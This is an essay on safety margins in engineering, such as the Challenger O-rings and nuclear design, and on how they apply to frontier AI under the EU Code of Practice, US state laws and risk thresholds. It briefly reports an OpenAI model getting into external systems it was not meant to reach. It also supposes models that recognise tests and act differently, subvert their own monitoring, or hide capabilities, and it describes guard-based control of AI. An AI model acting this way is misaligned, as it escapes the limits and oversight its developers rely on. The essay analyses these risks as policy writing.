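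The strength of a layered safety system depends on whether its layers fail independently. If each of three barriers independently fails one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. If one event in a thousand can disable all three at once, the combined chance is at least one in a thousand, however good each barrier is on its own. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power station's outside electricity and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the emergency generators, so the operators could not cool three of the reactors.

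A strong early barrier can also lead people to neglect later ones. The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four flooded, so the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

Fail-safe design makes a system fall into a harmless state when something goes wrong. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction without anyone having to act. The dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep, works on the same principle. Fail-safe design only helps where a harmless state exists, so it cannot protect an aircraft in flight by stopping it.

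Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still do its job if any one of its components fails. If a reactor needs one pump for emergency cooling, its designers install at least two, with separate power supplies. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the equivalent rule for civil aircraft, which is that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can go wrong. Two of these aircraft crashed after a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down.

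Nuclear engineers also set a design basis, which is the worst conditions, such as the largest earthquake or flood, that a plant must survive. A design basis that is too mild can undermine every barrier that relies on it. The tsunami at Fukushima was much higher than the one the plant's designers had planned for.

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster for the US president, and wrote an appendix to its report. One of the appendix's main subjects is the misuse of a safety factor.

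On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rings or blown past them. Feynman recounts in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the erosion on one of these flights had gone a third of the way through a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after it was cut to a depth of one radius, so officials said that they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman compared the O-ring erosion to a crack that appears in a beam of a new bridge under the expected load. If the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam, the bridge stays up, but its design has still failed and there was "no safety factor at all". A factor of safety is strength beyond what a part needs under its expected load. The designers of the O-rings had expected no erosion, so any erosion meant that they did not understand the joint and had no grounds for ruling out erosion three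 times as deep on the next flight.

NASA predicted erosion with a formula whose constants were fitted to data rather than derived from physics. Some measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half. Given that scatter alone, a predicted erosion of one third of the radius could easily turn out to be two thirds, which would cut the supposed safety factor from 3 to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, which added further uncertainty. Cold stiffens rubber, and the morning of the launch was much colder than that of any earlier shuttle flight.

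Feynman found a similar drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, an engine could run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. After a turbine blade cracked at 1,375 seconds, measured at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. In later experiments, blades cracked after only 1,150 seconds. Officials could still say that no engine had failed, because they now counted a blade as a failure only if it broke completely.

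Working engineers estimated the chance of losing a space shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

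AI developers could easily repeat the O-ring mistake of claiming a safety factor because a failure did little damage. In 2026, an OpenAI model got into external systems during a cyber test. It did not cause a catastrophe, but that is not evidence of a safety margin, because OpenAI had not meant the model to get into those systems at all. OpenAI avoided the mistake by treating the incident as a warning.

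### Whether an AI model meets the conditions

Engineering margins work well because structures like bridges and ropes meet conditions that engineers seldom have to spell out:

1. Engineers can measure the load, in the same units as the strength.
2. They know how the part fails.
3. They have data from tests or from long service.
4. The load does not adapt to the design.

Engineers can measure a crane's load in tonnes, but nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is. If one model scores 40 per cent on a biology test and another scores 80, the second is not necessarily twice as useful to someone building a weapon, because the scores depend on which questions the testers chose. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) nevertheless recommends that developers demonstrate a margin of safety between a current model and a plausible version with dangerous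 capabilities. Developers would track this margin by testing models on tasks of varying difficulty that stand in for a dangerous task or make up parts of it. They could use the results to tell which of two models is closer to being dangerous, but not to calculate a safety factor such as 1.5, at least until someone works out how the scores relate to harm.

AI developers also know little about the conditions their models will face. The designers of an autopilot start by describing its operating environment, including the weather, the sensors and the trained pilots who will use it. A general-purpose model may be used in thousands of applications. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that its developer usually doesn't know what those applications are or what protections other companies will build around the model.

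AI models also fail to meet the second condition. Metal fatigue starts with small cracks that grow, so inspectors know what to look for. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers cannot at present understand the inner workings of a learned model well enough to show that it will avoid faults. Using a factor of safety also assumes that a system that withstands a severe test will withstand a milder one, as a bridge that holds twenty tonnes will hold ten. This may not be true of a model, which may resist a sophisticated attempt to get around its refusals but give in to a simpler one with unusual wording.

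*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) suggests a way to apply a safety factor to machine learning. Let *R*(*h*, *θ*) be the expected loss of a model *h* under conditions *θ*, where a higher loss means worse performance, and let *R**(*θ*) be the lowest loss any model could achieve under those conditions. The designer chooses the *h* that minimizes the largest value of *R*(*h*, *θ*) / *R**(*θ*) across all *θ*. The aim is a model that never does many times worse than the best possible one under the same conditions. This could work for a program that reads X-rays at different hospitals, because its designers can say roughly how the hospitals differ. It would help much less with a general-purpose model, because the designers would first have to specify every condition that matters, including requests nobody has thought of yet.

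AI developers have an advantage in testing because they can run a model millions of times without damaging it, whereas engineers who test a wing to its ultimate strength destroy it. But the safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft was based on years of flying, and AI developers replace their models within months. There is also no record of extreme harm from AI from which to work out how large a margin would prevent it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe the numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, but consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for critical systems, which typically have to fail less than once in a billion uses.

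AI models depart furthest from the last condition. Unlike wind acting on a bridge, people who want to misuse a model look for its weaknesses. If each harmful request has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past a filter, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Attackers who learn from each attempt will need fewer, and they can share what worked. The model may adapt too, if it recognises a test and behaves differently from how it would in use.

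Conventional engineers have some experience of loads that adapt. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have gone faster or braked later, which uses up part of the margin. Designers of banks and nuclear sites plan for thieves and saboteurs, and security specialists use the term "design basis threat" for the most capable attacker that a site's defences must stop. But bridge designers have not traditionally taken responsibility for misuse, and their factors of safety do not allow for it, whereas misuse is one of the main loads on a model capable of extreme harm.

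The numerical factor therefore carries over badly, and safety engineers who write about AI mostly recommend other methods. *Safe AI* (2022) considers traditional safety engineering unsuitable for AI and recommends basing assurance on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining uncertainty is tolerable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends assuming that models will fail and concentrating on the fail-safe measures around them. For example, *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) suggests that a system should hand over to a person when it detects an anomaly. This works for a model that answers customers' emails but is harder to apply to a team of AI agents halfway through changing a company's software, because stopping there may leave the software broken.

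Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on defence in depth. They would surround an AI model with guards, which are systems that check what it does and block anything unacceptable. Simpler guards would check the complicated ones, down to a last guard that engineers can verify by ordinary means. When they reviewed corporate and national safety frameworks in late 2024, they found no mention of such arrangements. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they argue that assurance should aim at the safe use of AI rather than at "safe AI".

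Guards work better for self-driving cars than for chatbots, because a simple system can check whether a car is about to hit something. No simple system can tell whether an answer about virology will help to start an epidemic. A guard for a chatbot may need much of the model's own knowledge, and it may then have some of the same blind spots.

The single-failure criterion is easier to apply because it requires neither probabilities nor a unit of danger. A developer can list its safeguards, suppose that each in turn has failed completely, and ask whether someone could then use the model to cause extreme harm. A developer fails this check if refusal training is the only safeguard that prevents a trained team from using the model to make a workable pathogen, however well the training did in tests. Even if a developer passes, one attack could still defeat several safeguards at once.

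Engineers often accept some failures from a new technology and learn from them, as the early builders of steam boilers did. Bloomfield and Rushby support this approach for AI only where people can recover from the damage. Where the damage would be irreversible, they would apply the same methods to early warnings and near misses, so that developers can impose controls before a system becomes critical. NASA had such warnings before the *Challenger* launch, because O-rings had eroded on earlier flights.

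## The safety margin required by the European Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, says developers of the most advanced AI models should apply a safety margin whenever they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part in the drafting. The Code gives no figure for the margin, whereas aircraft designers have a factor of 1.5 and makers of lifting ropes a factor of 5.

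### Whom the Code covers

The chapter accompanies the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Such models are at least as capable as the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the European market. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

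The Act may also apply to models that companies never release to the public. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

Article 55 does not mention a safety margin. The Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to it, while those who don't sign have to show compliance some other way. The Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the "presumption of conformity" that *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) attributes to signatories seems too strong. The duty to reduce systemic risk is therefore binding, and keeping a margin is part of one accepted way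 to fulfil it.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The list was a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention to matters such as fundamental rights.

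### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer judges a model's risks in four steps:

1. It divides each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.
2. It describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.
3. It justifies why using them in this way keeps the risk acceptable.
4. It applies these criteria to the model with a safety margin.

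Suppose a developer sets three tiers of cyberattack capability. A first-tier model can explain known flaws, a second-tier model can break into poorly defended systems, and a third-tier model can break into well-defended ones without human help. The developer accepts a second-tier model with filters and monitoring, but accepts a third-tier model only with stronger protections. The third tier starts at a score of 50 per cent on a set of difficult tasks. Without a margin, a model that scored 49 per cent would count as second-tier. With a margin of 20 points, called a capability buffer, the developer would apply the third-tier rules to any model that scored 30 per cent or more.

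The developer must define the tiers by capability, as in the 2023 rule, but may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria, unless it is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

The requirement for an unreached tier prevents a developer from running out of thresholds. It also makes the developer plan ahead, because its framework must outline the protections for each tier and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Astra reached Critical, the top level in version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework. Unless OpenAI defines its tiers differently for the EU, it now needs another tier above Critical.

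A developer must also judge the overall risk, which can be unacceptable even if each separate risk is small. If four independent risks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 250.

### The three uncertainties

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for possible changes in the source of the risk, errors in the assessment, and failures of the protections.

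The risk comes mainly from what the model can do, and that can change after the tests. A developer might test a model in March and connect it to protein-design software in June. The March results would then understate how much the model could help someone working on a pathogen. Further training and more computing power for each answer can have the same effect.

Assessments can be wrong even if the model stays the same. The Code gives under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments as examples of what to consider. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5 to 71 per cent with better supporting software, an increase that a 20-point margin would not have covered. If a developer's earlier tests typically missed a third of what users later got its models to do, it should expect the next test to miss about as much.

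Safeguards can fail because people or the model itself circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. A user might circumvent a filter by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model with the filter deactivated. A misaligned model might subvert the monitoring of its own work. If a developer expects its safeguards to fail one time in a hundred but they fail one time in ten, the expected number of deaths is ten times what the developer calculated.

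This list is closer to Hansson's view of safety factors than to the view of the NASA engineers, who do not count on spare strength to make up for a faulty analysis. The engineers' objection applies here too, because a developer could test carelessly and claim that the margin covers its mistakes. The Code partly guards against this by separately requiring evaluations that are at least state of the art.

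The three uncertainties are hard to express as one number. The first two affect how capable the model is, so a developer can allow for them with a gap in test scores. That gap does not address the third, which affects how much harm gets past the safeguards. A developer could allow for the third by adding an independent safeguard that would still prevent extreme harm if the main one failed completely.

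### Deciding whether to proceed and reporting the margin

Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This goes further than the 2023 rule, which concerned deployment. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It may have to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it must add protections and then repeat the whole assessment. Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer that intends to publish them needs to set an adequate margin before release.

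The developer itself determines whether the risks are acceptable, using tiers and a safety margin that it also chose. Measure 7.2 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, check the result. In a Model Report to the Office, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how it reached the decision to proceed.

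The AI Office can use the conditions to check the margin. Suppose a developer writes that its justification would fail if outsiders got past its filters more than once in 1,000 attempts. If its testers got past them once in 900, the developer has already exceeded that limit and has no margin. If they got past once in 50,000, it has a margin of a factor of 50, at least against attackers no better than the testers. A report that names no such conditions would be a bad sign, even if it claimed a large margin.

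The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except those that national security laws require. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim version without delay, and that version must include the details of the margin. The developer must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

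The public may see much less. A developer has to publish a summary of its framework and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The published version of a Model Report must describe the results and protections at a high level, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's framework.

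Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer can argue such a case in public. It divides its case on misalignment into separate claims and grades them with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Either could make an assessment wrong. To turn the first into a safety margin, a developer has to work out how much stronger the covert capabilities could be before its argument fails.

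### The case for and against setting no number

The Code does not specify how large the margin must be or how to calculate it. Even the estimate of risk can be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical".

One reason to leave the number out is that nobody knows what it should be. Toxicologists' factor of 100 was also arbitrary when regulators adopted it, but doses have standard units and test scores don't. A rule that every model must stay 20 points below a threshold would mean different things on different tests, and a developer could satisfy it by choosing a convenient test. The margin should also be wider for a contagious pathogen than for a cyberattack from which companies can recover, and wider for a published model than for one its developer can withdraw.

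A fixed number could also go out of date quickly. The experts finished the Code more than a year before Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level, and the AI Office has to review it only every two years. The Code instead requires what is "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. In principle, the standard therefore rises as methods improve. The Code also cannot legally create obligations beyond those in the Act, and a single compulsory figure might have looked like a new obligation.

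Critics can reply that a margin without a number or method is difficult to enforce. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk management standards typically use explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable, whereas frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the existing requirements leave developers a lot of discretion, and developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Two companies could both report a "substantial" margin, and the AI Office might be unable to tell which was larger.

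*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions it has little power over. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would help with the safety margin, because a regulator can challenge a developer's assumption only if it knows about it.

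AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) praises the Code for turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. That is fair for the procedure, but the margin itself is still vague. The drafters were right to leave out a universal number, because so little is known about how test scores relate to harm, but they had much less reason to leave out a method. The AI Office could ask every developer to report, for each of the three uncertainties, how large an error it has allowed for, what evidence supports that allowance, and how large an error would change the decision.

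Guidance of this kind does not require a new Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the Code's rules on who manages risk inside a company, includes a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for Measure 4.1 could provide guidance on the safety margin.

### California and New York

Neither of the two main American state laws on advanced AI requires a safety margin. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply protections, and review both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the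 company. A single incident counts as a catastrophe under the law if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so the law covers much smaller disasters than the 2023 paper's definition of extreme harm does.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though it does not forbid releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. A voluntary margin can therefore become enforceable in California once a developer writes it into the framework. OpenAI uses the same document for California and the EU, so a margin it adopts for the EU could become enforceable in California too. METR (2025) has written a template that combines the two sets of requirements and includes "appropriate safety margins".

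New York came closer to setting a standard for the decision to deploy. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts might have had to decide how much margin a reasonable developer keeps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and dropped the ban. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not to keep a safety margin.

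### Signatories and enforcement

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, and GovAI notes that the Code informs how the Commission judges their alternative ways of complying.

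For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

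Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

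It probably has limited capacity to check a developer's margin. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff to examine models from some of the world's richest companies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations. Evaluators inside a company could rerun its tests with better elicitation and try to get past its safeguards, which would reveal far more about the margin than a written report.

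## How much risk is acceptable and how capability thresholds follow from it

A developer that follows the European Code of Practice has to explain why its model's risks are acceptable, but it can describe those risks in words such as "moderate". Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations use numbers. A risk threshold for AI would also be a numerical limit, such as a rule that a model may not raise the annual chance of an attack that kills thousands of people by more than 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. For example, a developer might set one at the point where a model can guide a science graduate through every step of making a nerve agent.

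Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds deal directly with harm to society, while capability is only a proxy for it. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for every danger. If a company sets its thresholds for biology and hacking separately, it may accept a hundred times more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. A company that has stated a limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, after an expensive training run, that the risk it has found is acceptable.

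Risk thresholds are hard to apply because somebody has to estimate the risk, with few past incidents to learn from and the relevant information scattered. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about hostile groups. A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and rely primarily on the capability thresholds to make decisions. An estimate above the risk threshold could still trigger extra tests or a duty to notify the board or a regulator, but it would not settle the decision by itself.

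### Numerical limits in other industries

Most of the limits in this table come from Koessler and colleagues' review of other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the core damage figure as a benchmark.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
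| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

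These numbers are hard to interpret without their units. A flight-hour is one hour of flight by one aircraft. If the world's airliners fly 100 million hours a year, a type of failure that just meets the aviation limit will happen about once every ten years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for a year, so 400 reactors that just meet the core-damage benchmark would have one such accident every 25 years on average. Core damage also doesn't necessarily kill anyone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

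A risk limit for AI has to specify whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together, what period it covers, and where harm counts. If twenty developers each operate at a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 500 a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit companies' planning, though it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They would probably count harm anywhere in the world, whereas one American nuclear limit considers only people within a mile of the plant.

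A risk limit also has to be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios. US regulators used to allow a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total nearly unchanged.

Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries, though some have based them on risks people already accept, such as driving, or on weighing costs against benefits. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, but their limits for large accidents vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the probability allowed under British transport rules is 100,000 times the Swiss limit. An AI developer could therefore cite a respectable precedent for almost any limit it chose.

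### Why larger accidents often face stricter limits

The Dutch nuclear industry limits the annual probability of an accident with 10 × *N* deaths to 10⁻⁵/*N*². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in 1 billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, while a regulator who cared only about the expected number of deaths would make it ten times stricter. If the Dutch rule applied to an AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people, at the lower end of extreme harm, the limit would be 1 in 100 billion a year.

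This extra caution is reasonable because a thousand deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals and ruin a town that would have coped with the same number over thirty years. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where harm is more consequential and harder to reverse. The main argument against extra caution is that every death matters equally, so a government might save more lives by spending money on road safety than on preventing one rare disaster. This is a fair objection to treating an accident with 100 deaths very differently from ten accidents with 10 deaths each. It is less convincing for a pandemic, which can damage a society's ability to respond to it, and weak for extinction, which would also prevent all future lives.

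*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000 prompted by fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, applies this reasoning to a disaster that kills everyone. British policy on radioactive waste did not accept a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people, which is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. With some six billion people alive at the time, a disaster that killed everyone would cause the same number of expected deaths at a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 1 in a million billion. The paper concludes that an acceptable risk must be far smaller still. But nobody could show that a new technology met such a limit because, as with Hansson's ship, the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far larger than the limit itself.

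### As low as reasonably practicable

In many industries, a company that meets a risk limit may still have to reduce the risk further. Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, which originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, regulators set two limits. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit may not go ahead, whatever it would cost to make it safer. An activity whose risk is below the lower limit needs no further protection. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

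Suppose a monitoring system would cost an AI developer $10 million a year and cut the annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 1 in 10,000. It would prevent one expected death a year, and the developer could hardly call $10 million grossly disproportionate to that benefit. If the system cut the chance by only 1 in 10 million, it would cost $10 billion per expected death prevented, and the developer could reasonably refuse the expense.

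Critics say ALARP is vague, causes excessive caution and stifles innovation. But it has an advantage for AI, where risk estimates may be badly wrong. It requires developers to keep making cheap improvements even after they appear to have met the upper limit on risk, which gives some protection if their estimates were too low.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps for deriving a capability threshold. A company or regulator first chooses a risk threshold. Analysts then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, they identify the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the chosen risk threshold.

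Take an invented example in which a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Analysts estimate that 100 groups a year will attempt one with the model's help, and that this help raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model adds 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 expected attacks a year, or a chance of about 10 per cent. This is a thousand times the limit, so the safeguards may let through only 1 attempt in 1,000. In general:

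share of attempts that safeguards may let through = limit / (attempts per year × gain per attempt)

Both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Attempts per year | Gain per attempt (percentage points) | Share that safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
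| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 |

The regulator chooses the limit, but reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of ten too. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the most worrying estimates are right, the safeguards must stop all but 1 in a million attempts. The model needs no safeguards under the most reassuring estimates and a limit of 1 in 1,000.

To find the capability threshold, the developer runs the calculation in reverse, starting from its safeguards. If it is confident that they stop 999 attempts in 1,000, it can accept a model that raises each group's chance of success by up to 0.1 percentage points. Testers can't measure this increase by watching people carry out attacks, but they can measure how well people do at harmless versions of the separate stages.

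Suppose a biological attack has five stages, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and a group without the model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each one. Its overall chance of success is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent. If a model doubles the chance of success at two of the stages, the overall chance rises to 0.128 per cent, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points. The developer could therefore set its capability threshold at a doubling of people's success at two stages. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to detect a rise from 20 to 40 per cent reliably, which is close to the size of the laboratory trial with 153 participants. A trial would need more than 13,000 people in each group to detect the change in the overall chance directly.

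The threshold depends heavily on the safeguards. If they stop only 99 attempts in 100, the developer can accept a gain of 0.01 percentage points, and a model reaches the threshold when it raises success at a single stage from 20 to 26 per cent. A developer that publishes the model's weights has practically no safeguards and can accept a gain of only 0.0001 percentage points, which no realistic trial could detect.

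This calculation treats the stages as independent, but a group that is good at one is probably good at others, so its chance of completing all five is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a capable model might encourage more people to try. If the model attracted another 50 groups, it would add about 0.16 expected attacks a year instead of 0.1. Still, breaking the estimate into stages helps outsiders see which parts to dispute. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies ask different assessors about different stages, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the total towards a convenient answer.

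### Limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his limit on acceptable AI risk on nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are between 100,000 and a million times too dangerous. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), he asks companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements".

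Russell's figure for a meltdown is a thousand times stricter than the US benchmark for core damage, although the makers of some newer reactors calculate figures closer to his. His argument does not depend on the stricter figure, because extinction is so much worse than a meltdown. If anything, his limit is lenient, since by the reasoning in the collider paper it would be at least a million times stricter. The weaker part of his argument is his estimate of AI's current danger. His ratio implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which appears in the interview alongside technology executives' estimates of 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophe. Those estimates are personal guesses and do not refer to a single year, so they are not a basis for calculating how far AI exceeds an annual limit.

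Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants companies to replace such guesses with calculations. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports his view that agreement among several companies on the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system would create the political will for global safety rules. Their agreement would be better evidence if they used different methods, because otherwise they could all make the same mistake. Russell puts more of the responsibility on governments. According to NDTV, he has urged them to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

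In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), from another group at Berkeley, call for "good, not perfect" thresholds and propose some without numerical limits on risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches their threshold if it is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They doubt that risk estimates for rare catastrophes can give a clear line and expect a very broad range instead. A novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but nobody has reliable estimates of that chance, so they set the threshold conservatively.

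Raman and colleagues also suggest a stricter way to read test results. Suppose a trial finds that a model adds 0.05 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, but the figure could plausibly be as high as 0.2. The best estimate is below the 0.1 threshold in the earlier example, but the upper end is above it, and they would treat this as a reason to run a larger trial. They also think benefits can never justify an intolerable risk, whereas Koessler and colleagues think regulators should count the benefits when they set the limit. The two positions are closer than they sound, because somebody still has to decide which risks are intolerable, and it would be strange to ignore a model's medical uses in that decision.

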